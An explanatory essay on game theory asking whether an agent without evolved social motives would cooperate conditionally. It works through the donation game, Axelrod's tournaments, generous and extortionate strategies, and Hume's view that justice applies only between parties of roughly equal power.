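# Would an agent without evolved motives have reason to cooperate conditionally?

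## The question and the games used to study it

In game theory and evolutionary biology, cooperation means bearing a cost so that someone else gains. People and other animals cooperate a lot, but mostly conditionally. They tend to cooperate with those who cooperate back, and they often treat those who cannot reward or punish them worse than those who can. The usual explanation is that natural selection favored this behavior, because ancestors who helped freely and got nothing for it left fewer descendants than choosier ones. This leaves open whether an agent with no such ancestry, starting with only a goal, some beliefs and a way of choosing, would have reason to cooperate on the same terms or would do better to cooperate whatever others do.

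An agent owns a pump, and its neighbour's cellar has flooded. Lending the pump would take the agent one hour of work and save the neighbour three. If the neighbour owns a ladder that the agent will want next month, the agent has an obvious reason to lend the pump. If the neighbour is instead leaving the country tomorrow, owns nothing the agent could ever use, and knows nobody the agent will ever meet, the hours are the same but the agent will get nothing in return. Most people would still feel some pull toward lending it, out of sympathy, habit or a dislike of being the sort of person who refuses, but the puzzle concerns an agent that feels no such pull.

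An agent without evolved motives, here called a blank-slate agent, has a goal, beliefs and a decision rule (a method for getting from goal and beliefs to an action), but no inherited social motives such as sympathy, spite or a taste for status. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) repeats Steven Pinker's point that an agent with no motivation would do nothing at all, not even learn. The agent therefore needs some goal from the start, but the definition leaves open which one. It could be growing tomatoes or proving theorems. Because the agent lacks spite as well as sympathy, it has no urge to help the departing neighbour or to make the neighbour's last day worse.

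### Conduct and power

Cooperation may depend on the other party's conduct or on its power, which is the degree to which one party controls another's outcomes. An agent whose cooperation is conditional on conduct cooperates only with those who cooperate, have cooperated or would cooperate. If its cooperation is conditional on power, it cooperates only with those able to reward or punish it. An unconditional cooperator cooperates regardless of what the other party is, does or could do.

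An agent can care about how others behave without caring whether they have power over it. In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, decides alone how to divide a sum, and the other player, the recipient, has no move. In *The Open Strategy Dictator Game*, a tournament whose entrants each wrote a few paragraphs on how their player behaves, the dictator reads the recipient's text before dividing the sum. A dictator could give half to recipients whose text describes sharing and nothing to the rest. That rule depends on how the recipient would act with the roles reversed, even though the recipient can't respond within the single round.

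The ultimatum game provides the reverse case. One player proposes a division, and the other can veto it, leaving both with nothing. A proposer who offers a stranger more in this game than in the dictator game is responding to the veto, since it knows no more about the stranger's character. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, tested ten large language models on both games, and five offered more in the ultimatum game. Such a proposer does care about the recipient's conduct, because it expects the recipient to reject a low offer, but it isn't considering whether the recipient is someone who shares.

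### The one-shot donation game

Most work on these questions starts from the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation are usually credited with discovering it. In early 1950 they had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the story about prisoners came from Albert Tucker, who wanted to explain the game to psychologists. In the story, two suspects sit in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both keep quiet.

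The donation game is a prisoner's dilemma that needs only two numbers. Each player may pay a cost *c* to give the other a benefit *b*, with *b* larger than *c*. Take *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, which are the hours in the story of the pump, and let both players have something to lend. To cooperate is to pay, and to defect is to refuse. They choose once, neither seeing the other's choice. The agent's payoff comes first in each cell:

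| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Agent defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the other player cooperates, the agent gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the other player defects, the agent gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting gives the agent 1 more either way, which is the cost *c*. The agent controls whether it incurs *c*, but not whether it receives *b*. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation, meaning that it does better against every move the other player can make.

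The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the argument requires each player to know only its own payoffs. The agent doesn't have to guess what the other player is like or assume that the other player is rational. Since the other player can reason the same way, two players who follow the argument get 0 each when they could have had 2.

The same entry gives a more everyday version. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each can hand over their cap or keep it. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3. If they swap, each ends up with 3, and if neither hands over a cap, each has 1. If only one does, the giver has 0 and the keeper has 4. Subtracting 1 from each of these values gives the table above. An ordinary swap therefore poses the same dilemma whenever neither side can enforce the bargain.

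The numbers in the table measure how far each outcome serves a player's goal, whatever that goal is, so the players need not be selfish. Sterelny's *From fitness to utility* compares several models of human agency, the simplest of which treats people as if they act to maximise their material wealth. A blank-slate agent need not want wealth, or want anything for itself. The table still applies if one player wants to plant trees, the other wants to translate poems, and an hour of help is worth more to the receiver than to the giver.

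A goal that includes the other player's good would change the agent's payoffs. If the agent values each unit of the other's gain at *a* units of its own, it loses 1 unit by cooperating and gains 3*a*, so it cooperates whenever *a* is above one third, even if it gets nothing back. Its reason to help is terminal, because the other's good is itself a goal. Someone who lends the pump for the sake of the ladder has an instrumental reason, because the help serves some other goal. The definition allows a designer to give a blank-slate agent a goal that includes the neighbour's welfare, but that leaves little to argue about. The difficult case is *a* = 0, where every reason to help has to be instrumental.

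### Repeated meetings and settled rules

In a single meeting, the other player can't respond to what the agent does, but in a repeated game each player can reward or punish the other's earlier moves. The continuation probability, *w*, is the chance after each round that the same two players will meet for another. A pair plays ten rounds on average when *w* is 0.9 and two when it is 0.5.

Flood and Dresher's two colleagues often cooperated over the hundred rounds. In a comment on their draft, John Nash replied that this was no evidence about what would be rational in one round played alone. He also distinguished games with a known last round from games without one, and noted that a fixed chance of stopping after each round works like an interest rate applied to later payoffs. Tit-for-tat, the best-known conditional strategy for such games and a successful one, is to cooperate first and then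 copy the other player's last move.

Tit-for-tat is a disposition, a settled rule for how to act toward others. A disposition can be worth having even when the individual acts it calls for are not worth doing. The psychologist Howard Rachlin argues for this by comparing altruism with self-control. One altruistic act may bring the actor nothing, or do some harm, while a long pattern of such acts benefits the actor. The selfish option looks better at each decision, so only someone who refuses to decide case by case gets the benefit. Smokers trying to quit face the same problem if they decide about each cigarette separately. Rachlin adds that people can learn the pattern within a lifetime, with no special inherited mechanism. This is encouraging for the blank-slate agent, but perhaps only mildly, because his learners are humans, who have many other inherited traits.

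A strategy is weakly dominated if it is never better than some alternative and is worse against at least one opponent. If each −1 in the table were 0, for example, an agent would lose nothing by giving help that isn't returned. Cooperating and defecting would both yield 0 against a defector, but defecting would still yield 3 against a cooperator, while cooperating would yield 2. Cooperation would therefore be weakly dominated. Weak dominance is a less serious objection to a strategy than strict dominance, because an agent loses nothing by choosing a weakly dominated strategy if it is certain it will never meet an opponent against which that strategy does worse.

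Biologists more often ask whether a strategy is evolutionarily stable, which means that once it is common, no rare alternative can invade. In the one-shot donation game with random pairing, defection is stable because a lone cooperator among defectors gets −1 while they get 0. Cooperation isn't, because a lone defector among cooperators gets 3 while they get 2. Evolutionary stability is a property of a population over many generations, not of one agent making a single decision about its pump.

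### From natural selection to rational choice

Much of what researchers know about conditional cooperation comes from evolutionary models, so it matters how far those models apply to an agent that chooses its strategy. Their payoff comparisons clearly apply when the payoffs track the agent's goal, because the agent then has a reason to use a strategy that earns more than its rivals against a given set of opponents. But selection rewards reproductive success, while a designed agent's goal may have nothing to do with making copies of itself. The formulas often look identical, with "fitness" in one and "utility" (how far an outcome serves the agent's goal) in the other. Schulz (2014) warns that linking the two quantities requires great care.

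Skyrms (2002), in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and “The Logic of Decision”*, shows that whether cooperation can spread by selection in the donation game, even though defection dominates, depends on who meets whom. *R* is the chance that a cooperator meets a cooperator, minus the chance that a defector meets one. Cooperation has the higher fitness when *R* × *b* is greater than *c*, a condition named Hamilton's rule after the biologist W. D. Hamilton. For example, suppose one third of a population are cooperators, who meet each other 60% of the time, while defectors meet cooperators 20% of the time. Then *R* is 0.4. If *b* is 3 and *c* is 1, cooperators average 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8, defectors average 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, and cooperation grows. Cooperators can come to meet each other more often because relatives live near one another or because cooperators recognise one another.

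With these payoffs, *R* must exceed one third. The same threshold applied earlier to *a*, the weight an agent puts on the other's gain, but the match means little because *R* describes how a population sorts itself into pairs, not what an agent wants. A lineage of cooperators can prosper through sorting alone, even if no member cares about anyone else.

Whether a blank-slate agent placed in that population would cooperate depends on its decision rule. Skyrms takes his formula from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, whose decision theory weights each outcome by its probability given the act. An agent that follows this formula, and thinks the population's statistics apply to itself, treats its own cooperation as a sign that its partner will cooperate too, and it compares 0.8 with 0.6. An agent that counts only what its choice brings about will reason that its choice can't change who its partner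 is, so defection is again ahead by 1. Philosophers disagree about which agent is right. Their disagreement doesn't affect selection in Skyrms's model, because the strategies there don't choose anything and only become more or less common.

Selection can also produce organisms that choose badly by their own standards. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution, by Samir Okasha*, a review of Okasha's 2018 book, Birch describes an example from the economist Arthur Robson. An organism chooses between two lotteries. Lottery A gives 1 or 9 offspring with equal chances, and lottery B gives 1 or 8. An organism that wants offspring should choose A. But suppose one coin toss each year decides the outcome for every organism that chooses A, as a harsh winter might, while each organism that chooses B gets its own toss. Over one good year and one bad year, the A line multiplies by 9 and then by 1, so it grows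 ninefold. The B line multiplies by about 4.5 each year, so it grows about twentyfold. Selection therefore favours organisms that choose B, even though it gives fewer offspring on average, and no utility function makes their preference rational.

Cooperation may not be a case of this sort. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, another review of the book, Wilson lists six areas where writers have claimed that adaptation and rationality diverge, including cooperation, fairness and trust, and he reports that Okasha has a reply to each. Birch describes one way to reply, which is to pick a better utility function. If we count benefits to relatives, or a dislike of unequal shares, as part of the animal's goal, the seemingly irrational behaviour makes sense. That seems right for animals, but it doesn't help with the blank-slate agent, because the reply adds a social motive to the goal, and the blank-slate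 agent by definition hasn't inherited one.

Evolved creatures mostly inherit habits and feelings that helped their ancestors reproduce. The essay *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* makes this point, and mentions cheap chocolate as part of the new surroundings in which old appetites now operate. Cooperation may work similarly. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) simulated organisms that could not be sure whether they would meet a partner again. An organism that mistakes a one-off meeting for the first of many risks being cheated once, while one that makes the opposite mistake loses the benefits of cooperating in all the later rounds. Under this unequal risk, selection produced organisms that tended to cooperate even when the cues pointed to a single meeting.

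Part of that result carries over to a rational chooser. Suppose a blank-slate agent faces a partner who plays tit-for-tat, and the two will meet either once or ten times. Cooperating throughout earns 2 in the single meeting and 20 in the series, while defecting throughout earns 3 in both. Cooperation therefore has the higher expected payoff if the chance of a series exceeds one in eighteen, and the agent can work this out without any warm feelings towards its partner. But if the agent learns for certain that the neighbour is leaving tomorrow, it keeps the pump, whereas a person with the same information might well lend it anyway.

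## Repeated play between equals

If the neighbour is staying, the agent needs a rule for a series of loans of unknown length. The two play the donation game with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1 as before, and with a continuation probability *w* of 0.9. Each can give the other as much benefit as it can receive. Three rules are enough to begin with: always cooperate, always defect and tit-for-tat.

### Nine payoffs and one condition

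Matches last ten rounds on average, so a payoff that comes in every round counts ten times. Two players who cooperate throughout get 2 a round, or 20 in all. This happens whenever neither of them is an unconditional defector, because a tit-for-tat player then never sees a defection to copy. A defector gets 3 a round from an unconditional cooperator, or 30, while the cooperator loses 1 a round and ends at −10. Two defectors get nothing. A defector who meets a tit-for-tat player gets 3 in the opening round and nothing afterwards, and the tit-for-tat player loses 1 in the opening round and nothing afterwards. The agent's own payoffs are therefore:

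| Agent's rule | Other always cooperates | Other always defects | Other plays tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 20 | −10 | 20 |
| Always defect | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 20 | −1 | 20 |

The basic reason to cooperate conditionally is that unconditional cooperation gives a partner without sympathy no reason to cooperate back. That partner does best by defecting forever, which earns 30 instead of 20. Against tit-for-tat, the same partner gets 20 by cooperating and only 3 by defecting.

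Cooperating costs *c* now. If the partner plays tit-for-tat, it also brings *b* in the next round, which has probability *w* of happening. Each act of cooperation is therefore worth *wb* − *c* on average, whatever either player did before, so cooperating is worthwhile when *w* is greater than *c*/*b*. Here *c*/*b* is one third, and each act is worth 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 1.7. Over the expected ten rounds, this adds up to the 17-point difference between always cooperating, which earns 20, and always defecting, which earns 3. Because this value is the same in every round, no pattern of occasional defections can earn more than 20 against tit-for-tat. If *w* were only 0.3, always defecting would earn 3 and always cooperating about 2.9. Unequal power would give the two players different thresholds.

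Always defecting is also stable, because a lone tit-for-tat player among defectors gets −1 while they get 0. But this loss is small enough that a few tit-for-tat players do better than the defectors if more than one in 21 of their matches is with one another. In the one-shot game, rare cooperators needed one in three.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Players can choose from far more than three rules, too many to work through by hand. In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers who had written on the prisoner's dilemma to send in computer programs that would play it. Each of the fourteen entries played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. In each round, mutual cooperation gave each player 3 points and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector got 5 and a lone cooperator 0. Two programs that always cooperated would therefore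 score 600 points each, and two that always defected would score 200. Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won with an average of 504 points per game. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the full table of scores.

Tit-for-tat won the tournament without outscoring any of its partners. It defects only after its partner has, so it always finishes level or slightly behind. Another program outscored twelve of its partners but came eleventh.

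The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's word for programs that are never the first to defect. They scored about 600 points against one another, so their order depended on how they did against the other programs, largely two that he called kingmakers. Tit-for-tat scored 597 against each kingmaker, while the eighth-placed program scored 307 against one and 194 against the other. This 693-point difference was larger than the 491 points by which the eighth-placed program trailed tit-for-tat overall.

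Rapoport and colleagues reused the original scores but split the fifteen programs (including the random one) into three groups of five, with the group winners meeting in a final. Across all 756,756 possible splits, tit-for-tat won 11% of the time, while the programs that had originally come second and sixth won 30% and 25%. When only the eight nice programs played, tit-for-tat tied for last.

The scores suggest why. Both of those programs got 600 from tit-for-tat while it got 595, which is what two defections at the very end would produce: 198 rounds at 3 points, then 5 and 1 for the defector against 0 and 1. Apparently they were nice until it no longer mattered. The logic goes further than two rounds. In a known last round there is no future to protect, so both players should defect. But then nothing that happens in the round before can affect the last one, so they should defect there too,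 and so on back to the start. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* notes, mutual defection is the only equilibrium when players know the number of rounds. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone.)

In Axelrod's second tournament, players did not know when a match would end. Under the announced rules, a match had a 0.346% chance of ending after each move. In practice, Axelrod drew five match lengths beforehand, averaging 151 moves, and used them for every pair. Sixty-three programs took part, and the entrants had read his analysis of the first tournament. Tit-for-tat won again, although according to the review *Evolutionary games on graphs*, many of the new programs would have beaten it in the first tournament.

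The Fortran code for the second tournament's entries survives, but the program that ran the matches doesn't. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the entries working again and reran the event 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the reruns. Otto Borufsen's entry, which had originally come third, won most of the others. It behaves much like tit-for-tat but has extra routines for escaping runs of retaliation and for spotting hopeless opponents. Tit-for-tat was therefore the most likely winner, but a different set of random numbers could easily have produced another.

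The field also suited tit-for-tat. On average the programs cooperated in 75% of their moves, and Knight and colleagues think many entrants had designed theirs to cooperate with tit-for-tat because they had seen it win. With up to four outside strategies added, tit-for-tat still won between 61% and 85% of the time. But when 209 were added, making a field of 272, it missed the top sixteen, eleven of which were computer-trained. The leaders cooperated strongly with one another and seem to have exploited weaker strategies, as one would expect from the 30 in the table.

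Other large comparisons had similar results. In *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) trained strategies against more than 170 opponents, and the trained strategies all won standard tournaments against that collection. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in every setting. The tournaments are decent evidence that reciprocating works well when many others do it, but much weaker evidence for tit-for-tat in particular.

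### Drift toward unconditional cooperation

An unconditional cooperator in a population of tit-for-tat players earns 20, the same as they do, so selection favors neither. Unconditional cooperation can still spread by luck. Stewart and Plotkin (2013) point out in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that a new variant that doesn't affect anyone's payoff has a 1/*N* chance of eventually taking over a population of *N*.

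If a share *q* of the population cooperates unconditionally and the rest play tit-for-tat, a lone defector averages 3 + 27*q*, while everyone else gets 20. The defector does better once *q* exceeds 17/27, or about 63%. Defectors then multiply and replace unconditional cooperators until few are left. Tit-for-tat may recover after that, because in a population of only tit-for-tat players and defectors, it earns more than defection if its share exceeds 1/18. If its share has fallen below that, the population stays with defection. Punishing those who help defectors would block the drift, but ordinary tit-for-tat players don't do that.

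So tit-for-tat fails the strict test of evolutionary stability even though it resists defectors. For an agent that chooses its rule, whether tit-for-tat is better than always cooperating depends on the possible opponents. Against the three in the table, tit-for-tat does as well as always cooperating in two cases and loses only 1 instead of 10 to a defector, so always cooperating is weakly dominated. This changes if we add an opponent that defects first and then copies the agent's last move. Against this opponent, an unconditional cooperator loses 1 in the first round, gets 2 in every later one, and ends with 17. A tit-for-tat player answers the first defection with its own, the opponent does the same, and the two take turns defecting until the match ends, which leaves the tit-for-tat player with about 9.

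### Mistakes and forgiveness

One mistake can put two tit-for-tat players in the same pattern. If one means to lend the pump but forgets, the other retaliates in the next round, just as the first goes back to cooperating. The first then retaliates for the retaliation. Each now gets 3 and −1 in alternate rounds, an average of 1 a round instead of 2. Another mistake is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to restore cooperation. However rare mistakes are, the pair averages 1 a round in a long enough match, because rarer mistakes also mean a longer wait for one that restores cooperation.

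When Knight and colleagues reran Axelrod's second tournament with a 1% chance of flipping each move, cooperation fell from 75% to 65%, and tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten. Borufsen's program, which has a routine for breaking out of alternating defections, came tenth. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that the rerun is a bit unfair to the entrants, who would have planned for errors if the rules had mentioned them.

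The obvious repair is to forgive some defections. A player of generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after cooperation, and cooperates with some probability *q* after a defection. More forgiveness ends feuds faster, but with too much, a partner does better by defecting. A partner that cooperates in a given round instead of defecting gives up *c* and raises its chance of receiving help in the next round from *q* to 1. If the two are sure to meet again, that increase is worth (1 − *q*)*b*. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when (1 − *q*)*b* is at least *c*, so *q* can be at most 1 − *c*/*b*.

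With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, that limit is two thirds. A partner who always defects against such a player receives help in two rounds out of three, an average of 2 a round, which is what it would get by cooperating. If *w* is 0.9 instead of nearly 1, later help is worth a little less and the limit falls to 63%. This matches the figure for the drifting population, because a defector gains as much from partners who forgive 63% of the time as from a population in which 63% forgive everything. Mistakes do little harm at the two-thirds rate. Players answer a defection with another only one time in three, so a single mistake leads to an average of half a further defection.

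Two thirds is a maximum and may not be the best level of generosity. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* uses two standards for generosity. The first, like the two-thirds figure, is the highest level at which a population still resists a lone defector. The second is the level that gives the population the largest advantage over that defector. When dealings with one partner never affect dealings with another, strict tit-for-tat does best by the second standard.

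Win-stay lose-shift deals with mistakes differently. The player repeats its last move if it got 2 or 3 and switches if it got 0 or −1. If one player defects by accident, it gets 3 and defects again, while its partner gets −1 and switches to defecting. Both then get 0 and switch, so they are cooperating again two rounds after the mistake.

A win-stay lose-shift player that accidentally defects against an unconditional cooperator earns 3, so it keeps defecting until another accident stops it. The rule doesn't refer to power, but the player would treat a neighbour who couldn't retaliate the same way as one who chose not to. This exploitation protects a population of such players from drift, because unconditional cooperators who appear in it die out. Against a defector, a win-stay lose-shift player cooperates in every other round, so in long matches the rule holds out against defectors only if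 *b* is more than twice *c*.

### Extortion and generosity

These rules all depend on at most the last round. Any such rule can be described by four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible result of that round. *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) shows that some choices of these probabilities fix a relation between the two players' average scores, whatever the other player does.

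An extortioner might cooperate with probability 0.8 after mutual cooperation, 0.3 after being cheated, 0.5 after cheating a cooperator, and never after mutual defection. In an indefinitely repeated donation game with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, Press and Dyson's formula gives this player an average payoff exactly twice its partner's. If the partner always defects, both average 0. If the partner tosses a coin each round, it averages 0.57 and the extortioner 1.14. If the partner always cooperates, it averages 1.14 and the extortioner 2.29, more than the 2 the extortioner would get from mutual cooperation. A partner acting in its own interest would therefore cooperate fully, even though most of the gains go to the extortioner.

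In Press and Dyson's example, which uses Axelrod's payoffs and an extortion factor of three, the extortioner scores 3.73 and its partner 1.91, while mutual cooperation would give each of them 3. They also simulated a partner that made small changes to its strategy, and only ones that raised its own score. In every run, the extortioner reached the highest score its strategy allows. A longer memory doesn't help the partner. Tit-for-tat belongs to the same family of strategies, with an extortion factor of one, so both players get the same score.

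A partner who understands the scheme can also refuse to go along with it, hurting both players, in the hope that the extortioner will lower the factor. The game then resembles the ultimatum game, with the extortioner's factor as the offer. Refusing is useless if the extortioner has fixed the strategy and will not revise it.

However, extortion does badly in a population, because successful extortioners multiply and then have to play each other. Two extortioners who each demand twice the other's score can both get it only if they both score 0. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) makes this point about extortion in general. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) finds that strategies of this family aren't evolutionarily stable unless players can recognise others using the same strategy.

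Stewart and Plotkin looked at the other end of the family. Their generous strategies enforce a relation too, but a kinder one. Either both players get the full 2, or the generous player falls further below 2 than its partner does. Suppose it falls twice as far. Against the extortioner described above, the two relations together fix the scores, which work out as follows (the agent's own average per round):

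| Agent's strategy | Other is an extortioner | Other is generous |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion | 0 | 1.33 |
| Generosity | 0.67 | 2 |

The generous player loses to the extortioner, 0.67 to 1.33. But an extortioner among generous players gets 1.33 while they get 2 from one another, and a generous player among extortioners gets 0.67 while they get almost nothing from one another, so generosity spreads whether it is rare or common. In Stewart and Plotkin's simulations, with the same *b* and *c* and a population of 100, populations that began with extortion moved to generosity. When the simulations allowed every strategy with a one-round memory, the population spent over a hundred times longer near the robust generous strategies than chance would predict.

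A strategy is robust here if selection favours no possible replacement, which limits how generous it can be. In a large population, a generous player's score can fall below 2 by at most slightly less than twice as much as its partner's. Generous tit-for-tat at the two-thirds rate is too generous to be robust, because its partner loses nothing by defecting. Win-stay lose-shift isn't robust either, although it has done very well in simulations.

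In very small populations, defectors tend to win instead. With only two players, a strategy can take over by outscoring the other, even if both score poorly.

### What carries over to a rational agent

A blank-slate agent whose payoffs add up over rounds should cooperate with a tit-for-tat player whenever *w* exceeds *c*/*b*, even though the agent doesn't drift and the number of its copies doesn't depend on its score.

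But this advice about tit-for-tat players doesn't extend to everyone who behaves well. Cooperating benefits the agent when the partner's next move depends on the agent's last one. Unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors make the same move whatever the agent does, so the best reply to both is to defect. An agent that always picks the best reply helps reciprocators because they would otherwise withhold help. Since it also refuses defectors, it will look as if it were rewarding good conduct. A partner who can't or won't withhold help loses this protection, however kind it is, which makes the agent's cooperation closer to the kind that depends on power.

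The agent can also test whether a partner is safe to exploit by defecting once, cooperating in the next round, and watching what the partner does in that round. If the partner plays tit-for-tat, the agent loses 1.7 overall. If the partner cooperates unconditionally, the agent can then defect in every later round and gain 9.1 overall. When these are the only two possibilities, the test is worth making if the chance that the partner is unconditional exceeds about 16%. Tit-for-tat's tournament record is no reason to avoid the test, since its success came in fields where most programs retaliated.

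There is a weak case for cooperating unconditionally. With partners who are certain to reciprocate, it earns the same 20 as tit-for-tat and saves the work of remembering who did what. If that work reduces the payoff by 0.1 per partner, always cooperating is the better rule as long as fewer than one partner in ninety is a defector. It also avoids feuds over mistakes. But partners who learn about the rule have a strong reason to start defecting, so it works best with partners who don't find out or don't adjust. Forgiving some defections gets much of the same benefit without inviting defection, and the argument for it applies to any agent that makes mistakes or has partners who do.

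Stewart and Plotkin's result carries over less well. Extortion fails in their populations largely because extortioners meet each other. A single agent that expects its partners to adapt, and expects never to meet another extortioner, doesn't have this reason to be generous. Similarly, *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* finds that extortion does much better when the two players come from separate populations. An agent without spite that faces an extortioner will take 1.14 a round over nothing, unless it thinks that refusing will get it a better offer. However, an agent whose goal doesn't involve outdoing anyone lacks the motive that makes defection succeed in very small populations, where only beating the other player counts.

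Rationality alone doesn't settle how two such agents will play. The folk theorem, which *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) calls a landmark of the theory of repeated games, is roughly that almost any division of the gains can be an equilibrium if the future matters enough. Some pattern of play must be able to produce the division, and each player must get more than it could guarantee itself alone. In the donation game, a player can guarantee itself 0 by always defecting, so two players can settle on 2 each, or on 2.29 and 1.14, with each threatening to defect forever if the other departs from the pattern.

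The players can also settle on mutual defection, which is an equilibrium at every value of *w*. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated evolving populations of players who moved in turn and made mistakes. Selection led to a small number of outcomes, including constant defection and an alliance of cooperative strategies dominated by a forgiving one.

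If two blank-slate agents each expect the other to defect, both will defect and confirm the other's expectation. An agent's beliefs about its partner therefore matter as much as *w*. If the partner either plays tit-for-tat or always defects, opening with tit-for-tat is worthwhile when the chance of a reciprocator exceeds one in eighteen, the same threshold as in the drifting population. With *w* at 0.99, the agent risks 1 to gain 197, so the chance need only exceed one in 198. If the agent is certain that its partner will always defect, no value of *w* makes opening with tit-for-tat worthwhile.

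## Repeated play between a strong and a weak party

Both players in the last section could stop helping a partner who didn't help back. In *Of Justice*, a section of his 1751 book on morals, David Hume considered what happens when one side cannot retaliate. He imagined that humans lived among creatures that could reason but were too weak, in body and mind, to resist us or make us feel their resentment, however badly we provoked them. Hume thought the "laws of humanity" would bind us to treat these creatures gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could own nothing that we wanted for ourselves.

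Hume used "justice" to mean mainly the rules about property and promises, and he thought people have such rules only because they are useful. He argued for this by imagining circumstances in which the rules would do no good. If everything were as plentiful as air, nobody would bother with property. After a shipwreck, nobody would blame a survivor for grabbing whatever floats. The rules also do no good in the case of the weak creatures, at least for the stronger side, which would have to keep them. I leave my neighbour's goods alone partly so that my neighbour will leave mine alone, but the creatures are too weak to take mine anyway.

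Hume also describes a decent man who falls among ruffians. Hume says this man may ignore the rules that they ignore, and arm himself with anybody's sword. The ruffians lose the protection of justice by behaving badly, while the weak creatures don't have it however well they behave. According to *Hume on Resentment* (1980), Hume added rough equality to his conditions of justice in the 1751 version, whereas his earlier *Treatise* lists only moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness.

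Hume thought humans plainly stand in this relation to animals. Europeans, he wrote, had been tempted to imagine the same about the native peoples of America, and had treated them without justice or humanity. In every country, he added, men acting together were strong enough to deny women property, though women could commonly break up the alliance. The last two examples suggest that a strong party can misjudge its position, or lose that position when its allies leave.

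In Hume's argument, the creatures' only protection is human compassion, which a blank-slate agent lacks. They would have no protection from such an agent unless its goal happened to include their welfare. The agent also lacks spite, so it would leave them alone when they had nothing it could use, but this is a weak safeguard.

Contractarian theories, which derive moral rules from what self-interested people would agree to, have the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* explains that each party must benefit from including all the others, so everyone included must be able to contribute something or at least threaten to cause trouble. This may leave out severely disabled people, the global poor and animals. Sugden (2019), in *Hume’s theory of justice and Vanderschraaf’s Vulnerablity Objection*, quotes David Gauthier, a leading contractarian, accepting that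 such a morality excludes animals and people disabled from birth. Stark (2009), in *Contractarianism and cooperation*, notes that even John Rawls, who bases claims to justice on personhood, endorses Hume's idea that justice applies only among people of equal ability.

In *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, Eriksson (2022) points out that a party can be weak because it has little to give or because it can do no harm. Hume's creatures might be very productive, but they can't withhold what they produce. In the best available model of unequal reciprocity, the weak party has less to give but can always refuse to give it.

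### When the strong party stops cooperating

In *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas*, Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues (2025) change only the size of the benefits in the repeated donation game. Each party still gives up *c* to help. The strong party's help is worth (1 + α)*b* to the weak party, and the weak party's help is worth (1 − α)*b* to the strong one, where α is 0 for equals and always less than 1. A round of mutual cooperation still produces a total benefit of 2*b*, so inequality changes only how that benefit is divided.

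Between equals, helping a tit-for-tat player was worthwhile when *w* exceeded *c*/*b*. The strong party gets back only (1 − α)*b*, so its condition becomes

*w* > *c* / ((1 − α)*b*).

The weak party's condition is the same with a plus sign in place of the minus, so it is easier to meet. Colnaghi and colleagues use *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.4 in most of their examples, which gives these thresholds for *w*:

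| α | Strong party receives | Weak party receives | Strong party's threshold | Weak party's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.25 |

Since *w* is always below 1, two tit-for-tat players can't sustain cooperation once α reaches 0.6. At that point, the strong party gives up as much to get the weak party's help as it gains from that help.

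The strong party can stop cooperating well before then. In the pump example, with *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and *w* = 0.9, the strong neighbour cooperates if α is 0.5, because mutual cooperation gains it 0.5 a round, or 5 in all, while defecting gains it 1.5 once. If α is 0.65, it does better by defecting, which gains it 1.05, while mutual cooperation gains it only 0.05 a round, or 0.5 in all. Both neighbours would still gain from cooperating, the weak one by 3.95 a round, but the help the weak neighbour could withhold is worth too little to the strong one to deter it from defecting.

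Inequality also means the strong party must be more confident that its partner will reciprocate before it has reason to cooperate. Between equals with these payoffs, opening with tit-for-tat was worthwhile if the chance of meeting a reciprocator exceeded 1/18 (about 6%). With α at 0.5, the strong party needs a chance above 2/9 (about 22%), while the weak party needs only about 3%. A strong agent that is unsure about its partner may therefore never start cooperating, even when *w* is high enough for cooperation to last.

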